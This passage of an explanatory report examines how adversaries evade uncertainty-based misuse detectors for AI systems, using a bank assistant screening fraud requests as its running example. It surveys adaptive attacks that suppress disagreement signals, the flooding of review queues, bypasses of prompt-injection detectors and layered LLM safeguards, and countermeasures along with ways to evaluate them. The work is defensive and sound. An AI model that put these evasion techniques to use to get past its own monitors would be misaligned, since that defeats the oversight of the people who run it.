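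Carlini and Wagner's dropout detector caught most attacks by adversaries unaware of it, but an attack aimed only at the label was enough for Feng, Rudner and colleagues, probably because the two attacks had different targets. Carlini and Wagner's unaware adversary attacked the network without its detector, whereas Feng, Rudner and colleagues attacked the average prediction of ten random versions. An image that changes this average has to fool most of the versions, which then tend to agree.

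Their most relevant experiment for misuse detection began with images that were already unfamiliar. Networks trained on digits are normally very uncertain about pictures of clothing, and both the dropout and the Hamiltonian network scored 84% at separating the clothing from real digits. After small changes to the clothing pictures, the score fell to 20% for the dropout network and 47% for the Hamiltonian network. The dropout network now kept the clothing and discarded the digits. The fraudster who writes to the bank in Swahili similarly has to make an unfamiliar message look ordinary.

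These wider tests used predictive entropy rather than mutual information, and the two can respond differently to altered images. They have little room to differ on digits, because mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. The networks are already very confident about ordinary digits, so an altered image with even lower entropy must also have very low mutual information.

Inputs altered to fool one model without raising its uncertainty can also fool a quite different model. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) altered inputs so that a Gaussian process classifier got them wrong with about 95% confidence and about as little uncertainty as before, then gave the same inputs to a Bayesian neural network. On ordinary data, and on inputs from a standard attack that ignored uncertainty, the neural network was generally more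 uncertain when it was wrong. On the altered inputs this pattern reversed, and the network was often wrong with low uncertainty. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples for the Gaussian process. Still, the result suggests that different models learn similar cues for when to be uncertain, so an adversary may not need a copy of the model under attack.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, showed that an adversary can push uncertainty both up and down. They trained a small Bayesian network on digits and used letters from A to J as unfamiliar images. Before the attack, predictive entropy was low for digits and high for letters. Modest changes of the same size to either the letters or the digits nearly eliminated this difference. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, presumably because the versions of the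 network can be unsure in many ways but can all be confident in only a few.

They also tested how much an adversary loses by knowing less, using a network that estimates a wine's value from 11 measurements. The adversary tried to raise one wine's estimated value from 1.4 to 3. Keeping the network's design secret gave almost no protection in this test, since an adversary who did not know it did about as well as one who knew everything. Restricting access to the data gave some protection. An adversary with only a third of the training data typically fell 0.73 short of the target, and one with only the seven least useful measurements typically fell 1.36 short, which is close to failure.

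There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that detecting altered inputs is much easier than classifying them correctly. Feng, Rudner and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr that a sufficiently good detector of altered inputs can be turned into a classifier that labels them correctly. Roughly, the classifier searches near a suspicious input for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. This search could take far too long in practice, but the result still means that a claim to detect every attack is nearly as strong as a claim to withstand every attack. Nobody has built a classifier that withstands every attack, despite many years of work.

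### Consistency under small changes

A detector can also vary the input instead of the network, as when the bank rewords a message. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on images. They rotated each image by two degrees, brightened it, added noise, raised the contrast, blurred it and compressed it. Their consistency score combined how often the label stayed the same with how much the confidence changed.

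On ordinary images, the consistency score was less accurate than plain confidence from a single pass and took 8 to 15 times as much compute. Across 16 combinations of classifier and dataset, consistency had an AUROC of 0.819 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones, compared with 0.876 for confidence. Kalita and Singh explain that a label flips only when the change moves the classifier's raw scores enough to close the gap between the top two labels. A single pass already shows that gap, and the scores moved by about the same amount for right and wrong predictions with similar gaps, so consistency was mostly a noisier measure of the same thing as confidence.

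Consistency did better when an attack had corrupted the confidence scores. Against an unaware adversary who could change each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255, it separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83, averaged over 14 networks. Plain confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the networks assign high confidence to the wrong label. A related score, which measured how far the network's inner features moved under the same six changes, reached 0.91.

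Kalita and Singh then used their knowledge of the detector to attack four of the networks. They allowed larger changes and varied how much effort they put into keeping the prediction stable.

| Effort to look stable | Labels changed, 4 steps | AUROC, 4 steps | Labels changed, 8 steps | AUROC, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
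| Heavy | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

The AUROC below 0.1 in the bottom row greatly overstates how well the adversary did. Attacked images looked more stable than ordinary ones at least 91% of the time, but more than nine in ten of the attacked images still had the right label. Those attacks had failed, so letting them through did no harm. The few attacked images with wrong labels were usually less stable than the rest.

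The middle row is more worrying because, with moderate effort, the adversary kept most of its ability to change labels and cut the AUROC from about 0.8 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh don't report how many of these attacks would have both changed the label and stayed under a realistic threshold, which is the figure an operator needs. They conclude that the adversary could fool the network or look stable, but rarely both, though they acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adaptive attack and that a stronger one might break this trade-off. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector also looked weak until they fixed it.

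*AdROD* (2026), a system for detecting objects on the road, shows a similar trade-off with an ensemble. Putting too much weight on reducing disagreement made an object-hiding attack worse at hiding objects. The two results suggest that having to keep every version in agreement on the wrong answer makes an attack noticeably harder, at least when the changes have to be small.

### Filling the review queue

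An adversary may also want more disagreement. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes two opposite threats. An adversary can lower the uncertainty of a bad input so that it escapes inspection, or raise the uncertainty of harmless inputs to overwhelm the inspectors. The paper gives the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are enough for a diagnosis. If someone raises the uncertainty for every patient, the hospital orders unnecessary tests and its staff fall behind. The adversary needs no medical knowledge, because the attack does not require the correct diagnoses.

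The bank has the same weakness. In the earlier example, its detector flags 10,390 messages a month, 400 of them harmful, and reviewers have time to read about as many as it flags. If someone sends 10,000 extra harmless messages that all score above the threshold, traffic grows by only 1% but the queue almost doubles. Reviewers who read the same number as before, chosen at random, then find about 204 of the 400 harmful messages. If they read the highest scores first and the extra messages score highest, they find almost none.

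Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but more misuse would go undetected. The verdicts would give no warning, because the classifier could still correctly label every extra message harmless. Ledda and colleagues describe earlier work in which the adversary deliberately left the predicted labels unchanged so that users would not notice.

Arce and colleagues found that uncertainty is easier to raise than to lower, which suggests that flooding is the easier attack. In their experiments with simple regression models, however, uncertainty was hard to raise where the model had plenty of relevant data, and the adversary had to move an input well outside the training data to have much effect. This is a serious obstacle when the altered input must resemble the original, but it matters less for flooding, because a message meant only to waste a reviewer's time can be as unusual as the sender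 likes.

Odd messages don't always produce disagreement, though, since a misuse classifier may give every strange but harmless message a probability near zero. A sender who can't see the scores wouldn't know which messages reached the review queue. Flooding is also easier to notice than evasion, because reviewers see every message that adds to the queue.

### From images to requests

These experiments used images or tables of numbers rather than messages. Someone altering an image can make thousands of tiny adjustments and use the network's parameters to calculate which ones will help. The smallest possible change to a message is a single character, and changing a word may change the meaning. The calculations behind most of these results therefore don't apply directly to text, and finding a blind spot is likely to take longer. But blind spots aren't specific to images, and the Swahili fraud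 request may fall into one even if its sender isn't trying to evade detection.

The fraudster also can't see the classifier's scores, only whether the assistant answers, refuses or delays, and each failed attempt may bring the account to a reviewer's attention. That puts the fraudster in a much weaker position than the adversaries in most of the image experiments. But Carlini and Wagner's altered digits worked on a different network from the one used to make them, and Grosse and colleagues' inputs worked on a different kind of model altogether. If the bank built its classifier by adding adapters to a publicly available language model, anyone could obtain the same base model.

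Randomness in the passes can even help someone who makes several attempts. The first fraud request in the table above has a 33% chance of escaping review when the bank runs five passes. If the bank drew new random versions for each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts would escape review is about 70%, although on average two of the three would go to a reviewer.

An adversary's main advantage with text is that a fraud request doesn't have to resemble an original. In the image experiments, the alterations had to be small because a person was supposed to see the same picture. The best result for dropout was that it forced adversaries to make larger changes, and the trade-off that Kalita and Singh found also appeared under a strict limit on the size of the change. An adversary can phrase a fraud request however they like, so a defence that only forces larger changes may not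 hinder them much.

An attacker's request must still be intelligible to the assistant and get a useful reply, so the harmful meaning must be somewhere in the text. This limits the attacker, because a classifier that interprets text as well as the assistant could in principle find that meaning. A cheaper classifier may miss it, however many passes it makes.

The closest evidence on text comes from Grosse and colleagues, who included a spam filter among their tests. Very small changes were enough to make the Gaussian process classifier confidently wrong about an email. But the filter worked on numbers that summarise an email, such as the frequency of certain words, and the experiment changed those numbers directly. It did not test whether someone could write an email that produced the changed numbers and still conveyed the spammer's message.

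Most people who ask the bank's assistant for help with fraud probably don't know that the detector exists, so the results for unaware adversaries describe them better. Even those results probably overstate how well the detector works, because most came from attacks on one fixed network. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once an adversary targets its score, and this warning applies to language-model safeguards in general.

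## How can a defender make evasion harder, and test whether it has?

Several countermeasures make evasion harder in tests on images, but there is no strong evidence that any of them works for misuse classifiers. Many earlier defences looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attacks, so a defender needs a good test before choosing a countermeasure.

### What the adversary knows and how often it can try

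A detection rate means little without a statement of what the adversary knew. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a filter for prompts, distinguishes three attackers. The first doesn't know that a filter exists, the second knows that one exists but not what rule it applies, and the third knows the rule and can target it directly. The experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the filter only against the first attacker. The paper claims no robustness against the third, which keeps its claim modest but lets a deployer see exactly what it covers.

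Adversaries also differ in what they can observe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those who can inspect a model's parameters, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. The bank's fraudster is in the last group.

Nasr and colleagues also assume plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. The bank cares about both, since it can close an account after a few failed attempts. It should therefore report how often the adversary succeeds within one try, ten tries and a thousand. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a budget of 10 for its adaptive attacker in tests on 30 scenarios, and gives those results separately from the results for fixed attacks. The number of trials also limits what a clean result can prove. If none of 100 independent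 attempts gets through, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

Defenders still need tests with adversaries who don't know about the defence, alongside adaptive tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses only prompts that are already public, on the grounds that a defence that fails against those doesn't need a harder test. Such tests are also closer to what the bank usually faces.

### Why adaptive tests can still mislead

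After early failures like those Carlini and Wagner found, researchers began testing new defences against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all had come with such a test. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

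One of the thirteen defenses was an ensemble whose developers rewarded the networks for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong labels. They hoped this would make an altered image less likely to fool every network. They reported 48% accuracy on altered photographs, but their main attacks adjusted each image only ten times. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
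|---|---|
| Developers' attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The ensemble was the same in every row. The attacks in the first five rows took more effort but no new method. A defender can check for this problem by increasing the attack effort until the result stops changing.

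The evaluation of another ensemble failed a simpler check. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attack could change every pixel by half its full range. That is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so a classifier choosing among ten kinds of object shouldn't do much better than 10%. Tramèr and colleagues recognised the figure as a sign that the attack was malfunctioning, and traced the fault to unstable arithmetic. The bank could run a similar check on its own test. If the search is allowed to send any message, including an ordinary question about a loan, it should easily find one that the detector passes, and failing to find one would mean the search is broken.

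Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models five years later, in a worse form. They attacked twelve recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve were detectors for prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads contains instructions meant to take it over. An automated search got past three of these detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which the bank's fraudster cannot see. But people with limited information also succeeded in every case tested. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them.

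Nasr and colleagues conclude that no evaluation can prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail. They recommend that developers tell human testers how the defence works. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### What to measure

When a detector's passes are random, a single test can give a misleading result by chance. In the earlier example, one in five dropout versions objected to the first fraud request and one in a hundred to the second. With five passes, the first request shows no disagreement about a third of the time, and a tester who ran only one batch would then think it evades detection as well as the second. The tester should score every candidate over many batches, and the simulated adversary should do the same when deciding which wording to keep. This averaging is a standard technique for images,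 called expectation over transformation. Without it, the adversary may fail only because it misjudged which wordings work, and the test would then overstate how well the detector resists evasion.

The bank should compare repeated passes with a baseline that uses the same amount of computing. Five full passes use as much as one pass through a classifier about five times larger, or as one pass plus several small detectors. At a minimum, the bank should compare them with a single pass of the same classifier, and even that comparison can show little benefit from the extra passes. In tests reported in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout did almost exactly as well against adversaries unaware of the detection as the entropy of one ordinary pass.

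Defenders also need to report results separately for each kind of attack, at a fixed low false-positive rate, because an average can conceal a complete failure on one kind. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, with the threshold set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. The filter blocked every harmful request that had a strange-looking string attached, but none of the 100 that an automated search had disguised in fluent sentences. Averaged over the two kinds, it would have appeared to catch half. A guard model with 8 billion parameters caught 96–98% of both.

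An adversary has to fool the classifier as well as evade the detector, so Malinin and Gales propose a joint success rate, the share of attempts that do both. A misuse test must also require that the assistant then gives useful harmful help. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the improbability filter let through all of the undisguised harmful requests, but the assistant gave harmful help with only 7% of them, compared with 72% when the requests were fluently disguised.

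Automated judges make mistakes when deciding which replies count as harmful help. The language model that Alotaibi and Ahmed used as a judge declined to rate 240 of 8,003 replies. A second model rated 167 of those as harmful, so counting the unrated replies as failed attacks would have made the defences look more effective than they were. A human annotator then read 618 replies, most of them chosen because the first judge had given an uncertain rating or none, and rated 494 as harmful, compared with 402 for the automated judges. Nasr and colleagues warn that an adversary can fool such judges directly, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

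### A small test report

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two documents that give guidance on turning such measurements into decisions. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

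Suppose the bank tests two detectors, with these invented results.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unaware adversaries | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Caught at 1% false positives, unaware | 60% | 6% |
| Caught at 30% false positives, unaware | 75% | 88% |
| Caught at 1% false positives, adaptive | 15% | 5% |
| Adaptive attempts that evade and get harmful help | 40% | 80% |

If the report contained only the first row, the bank would treat the detectors as equals and buy the cheaper one. Both have the same AUROC, but A gives very high scores to most harmful requests and ordinary scores to the rest, while B gives only somewhat raised scores to nearly all of them.

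For a review team that can read 1% of traffic, the second row shows that A is better. Among a million messages with 1,000 harmful requests of a new kind, A would put 600 of those requests in the queue and B would put 60, each with about 10,000 false alarms. If the bank instead had a stronger model that could check 30% of traffic, B would be the better first stage.

In the last two rows, an adaptive adversary evades A 85% of the time, so the bank shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined fraudster. But fewer than half of the evading requests still get harmful help, perhaps because the disguise also makes them harder for the assistant to understand. A is therefore worth having against both kinds of adversary, though its value lies between what "60% caught" and "85% evaded" would suggest.

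### Ensembles built to differ

The obvious way to strengthen a disagreement detector is to make its members less alike. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two detectors that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 13.6% if their misses had a correlation of 0.6.

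Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure the correlation for seven safeguards around one language model, including a guard model, the improbability filter and two probes of the model's inner layers. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore could not show whether any pair shared weaknesses beyond this effect or was independent. These correlations also can't be used directly in the formula, which assumes that both detectors receive the same message, because the adversary wrote different prompts for each safeguard.

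Ensembles have done poorly under strong attack. Besides the diverse ensemble whose accuracy fell to zero, Tramèr and colleagues attacked one in which each network learned a different yes/no grouping of the labels, and reduced its accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The accuracy of a third ensemble, which mixed networks that store their numbers with different precision, fell to 1.5%.

All three ensembles merged their members' outputs into one label, and none rejected an image because its members disagreed. Tramèr and colleagues ask, in an exercise for the reader, whether the second ensemble would be more robust if it rejected every image on which its members' answers were not perfectly consistent. They don't answer the question, which is close to the one the bank faces.

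For the bank, real diversity probably means adapting several language models from different developers. The extra training takes little compute, but each model needs its own memory and its own pass. No one has tested whether such a group would disagree about a request written to evade it.

### Fresh or fixed randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness makes a defense less safe against attackers who keep trying. Drawing new dropout versions for every message prevents anyone from predicting them, but it also gives a repeated message a new chance to escape review. If a detector catches a message with probability c on each independent try, it catches all N tries with probability c^N. The first fraud request has a 67% chance of review with five passes, so the chance that all ten of ten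 tries are reviewed is only 2%, even if the fraudster sends the same message each time.

If the bank chose five dropout versions once and used them for every message, resending the same text would give the same result. The bank would still catch about 67% of requests like this one, however often each sender repeated them.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether unpredictability brings a compensating benefit in three image defences that add random noise to their inputs. For two of them, fixing the noise barely changed how well they withstood an adversary with full access, provided the first of these averaged at least about five noisy copies. The third kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, but rotating between three patterns matched the fresh noise. Most of the protection evidently came from other parts of the defences, such as averaging several passes.

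An older result seems to conflict with this. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) found that adding randomness to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, made it more robust in spam filtering and intrusion detection. The two findings are compatible if the gain came from more varied trees rather than from choosing among them unpredictably.

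Fixed versions require no extra resources and make the detector easier to test, but their blind spots are fixed too. A third of requests like the first would pass every time, and a wording that worked once would keep working until the bank changed the versions. Running more passes reduces this problem.

In the closest test on text, Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a defence that swaps 10% of a prompt's characters in four different ways, runs the assistant on each copy and takes a vote. It cut attack success from 32% to 5% for requests with a strange string attached, but only from 74% to 65% for the fluent disguises, a small gain for four times the computing. With a second, more cautious assistant, it gave no benefit on identical inputs. The defence counts votes and doesn't measure disagreement, so these results are only weak evidence about mutual information.

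### Prior Networks

A Prior Network needs only one pass. For a yes/no question it returns two numbers, which work like counts of the harmful and harmless training examples that resemble the input. Counts of 2 and 98 give a 0.02 probability of harm, and so do counts of 0.02 and 0.98, but the second pair represents far less evidence. Mutual information can be calculated directly from the counts. Training raises the counts on familiar examples and moves both towards 1 on unfamiliar ones. When both equal 1, every probability of harm from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

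This gives the developer direct control over where the network is uncertain, whereas dropout leaves it to chance. Malinin and Gales trained one Prior Network on small photographs, using pictures of other objects as the unfamiliar examples, and a second that also saw images altered by a simple single-step attack. Against stronger attacks by an unaware adversary, the joint success rate exceeded 90% for both an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. It peaked at 80% for the first Prior Network and 15% for the second.

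Malinin and Gales then gave the adversary full knowledge of the detector. The adversary could force its chosen label on the ordinary network almost every time, but it succeeded on the two Prior Networks only 45% and 40% of the time, after many more steps.

These are the most encouraging figures for any uncertainty-based detector in this section, but they fall short of the standard above in two ways. Malinin and Gales measured joint success at the threshold where it equals the detector's false positive rate on ordinary images. A joint success rate of 15% therefore comes with 15% false positives, and more attacks would get through at the bank's 1%. The adaptive attack also ran for at most 100 steps, which may be too few, since the diverse ensemble had looked much stronger after 50 steps than after 250. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks.

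Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues ran some of those tests on a Prior Network and three related models in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). None of the models reliably detected images altered by a strong attack that aimed only to change the predicted label. Other attacks targeted the uncertainty estimate and made pictures of house numbers look familiar to networks trained on other photographs. Detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, then fell from 54–83% to 15–21%.

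Kopetzki and colleagues also trained the models on attacks, and found that this protected them on either familiar or unfamiliar inputs, but not both. At one noise setting, a Prior Network trained on attacks against its uncertainty provably recognised 99% of unfamiliar pictures as unfamiliar under small changes, but only 1% of familiar pictures as familiar. At another setting, it recognised all of the familiar pictures and none of the unfamiliar ones. At the bank, the first setting would send nearly every message to review, and the second would send none of the strange ones.

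A Prior Network saves the cost of repeated passes but requires special training, including a supply of unfamiliar examples. Neither study used text.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, which puts attacked inputs into the training set and makes new ones as the network changes, is the best-established way to protect an image classifier's labels. Ledda and colleagues asked whether it also protects uncertainty, without any special training for that purpose. They argue that it should, because it makes a network less confident. In their analysis of a two-label problem, a network that would ordinarily learn the true probability z instead learns

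z − β(2z − 1)

where β is the most that an adversary can shift the network's output. The formula moves every probability towards 0.5. If β is 0.2, a harmless message with a true probability of 0.02 gets 0.21, and its entropy rises from 0.14 to 0.75 bits. An adversary who wants the network to look certain then has further to push it. The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between network and adversary, which real training may not.

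Ledda and colleagues tested 23 published image classifiers with this kind of training. For six of them, they measured how well entropy picked out objects from unfamiliar classes, before and after an attack that made the objects look familiar. The attack lowered the AUROC from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks, and to 0.35 for the sixth. Networks without such training do worse, since even small changes can make unfamiliar pictures score below every familiar one. But the AUROCs after the attack are still far too low for a team that can review 1% of traffic.

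Ledda and colleagues used single-pass entropy throughout, so the effect on disagreement is unknown. Higher entropy would raise the maximum possible mutual information, which would allow more disagreement between passes, but the passes might all agree on 0.21. They also say that their attacks weren't exhaustive, and they mark one network's excellent result as unreliable because the network's design may have hampered the attack.

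The method makes training slower, usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and is harder to apply to text, where generating good attacks takes much longer. Training on a stored collection of attacks is easier but seems to give little protection. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against one language-model defence of this kind from a reported 2% to 96%, and reached 100% against another.

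### Adding a distance score

In the MOOD benchmark, adding distance and perplexity scores to a classifier caught many more jailbreaks, but nobody had written those jailbreaks to evade the added scores. In principle, an adaptive adversary would have to keep the passes in agreement while also staying close to ordinary messages.

A single change to a request can sometimes evade both the disagreement check and the distance score. If dropout acts only on the last layer and the distance score uses the features entering that layer, a fraud request whose features match those of a question about a loan will have the same distance and the same disagreement as the loan question. Tramèr and colleagues found that imitating the inner features of an ordinary input was an effective way to evade many image detectors. A distance score is therefore more likely to add protection if it comes from a different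 layer or, better, a different model.

Such features can be fragile, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with a probe of a middle layer. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests. It blocked none of the fluent disguises, because the search had moved their scores into the harmless range. On a second, more cautious assistant, a probe of the same kind blocked 49% of the fluent disguises. A probe differs from a distance score, but both depend on the same kind of features.

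A distance score needs almost no extra computing when the features are already available, but its false alarms use up review time. Errors can also add up in ways that separate tests don't predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the figures for individual safeguards that their full stack of seven would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the measured rate was 83%.

### Limits on repeated attempts

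If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a fraudster has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 79% chance in thirty. Limiting attempts therefore helps, and it takes little computing. But it also inconveniences honest customers who rephrase a question after a refusal, and it works only as long as new accounts are hard to open.

The benefit of limiting attempts depends on how much the adversary learns from each one. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests with a language model that rewrote its own prompts, using about a thirtieth of the original search budget. Harmful requests got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% under the longer search, although the new method was less successful overall. A limit chosen from tests with one kind of attack may therefore be too loose for another.

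Attackers learn less from each attempt if the detector's scores are secret. *Composable Trust* points out that an attacker who sees only ordinary answers may not know whether an attempt worked. Secrecy protects the bank less, because a fraudster can usually tell whether a reply is useful. No study described here measured how a limit on attempts changes the evasion rate of a disagreement detector.

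### Reading an account's requests together

Looking for repeated disagreement across an account's messages can also turn a weak signal into a fairly strong one, as long as the messages are independent. Suppose a harmless message has a 1% chance of exceeding the disagreement threshold, and each of a fraudster's messages has a 30% chance. If the bank reviews any account with at least two such messages out of ten, it will catch the fraudster 85% of the time and wrongly review 0.4% of ordinary accounts.

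*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version of this idea for images. It compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of ordinary ones, using one statistic for how widely the inner features spread and another for how they respond to small random noise. To set a threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool in half at random many times, and records how much the halves differ by chance. It raises an alarm only if the real difference is larger than nearly all of these chance differences. This controls the rate of false alarms for batches that resemble the reference set.

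The test detected the attack almost every time with only ten images in a batch, all of them altered by at most 4 steps out of 255. Zhou and colleagues also tried batches in which as few as 20% of the images were altered, and report that the method withstood an adaptive attack. The result is recent and only one group has attacked the method, so given the history of the thirteen defences, it seems worth waiting for another group to try to evade it before relying on it.

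The guarantee has a serious gap for the bank because the test detects any difference from the reference set, harmful or not, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Ten harmless messages from a Swahili-speaking customer would all differ from the bank's English reference messages in much the same way, so the simple two-in-ten rule would also flag that customer far more often than 0.4% of the time. As with single messages, the bank would need a separate baseline for each language.

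Joint review requires the bank to store and link customers' messages, which costs money and reduces their privacy. It also delays any action until several messages have arrived, and it can't help with a fraudster who succeeds on the first attempt or spreads ten attempts over ten accounts.
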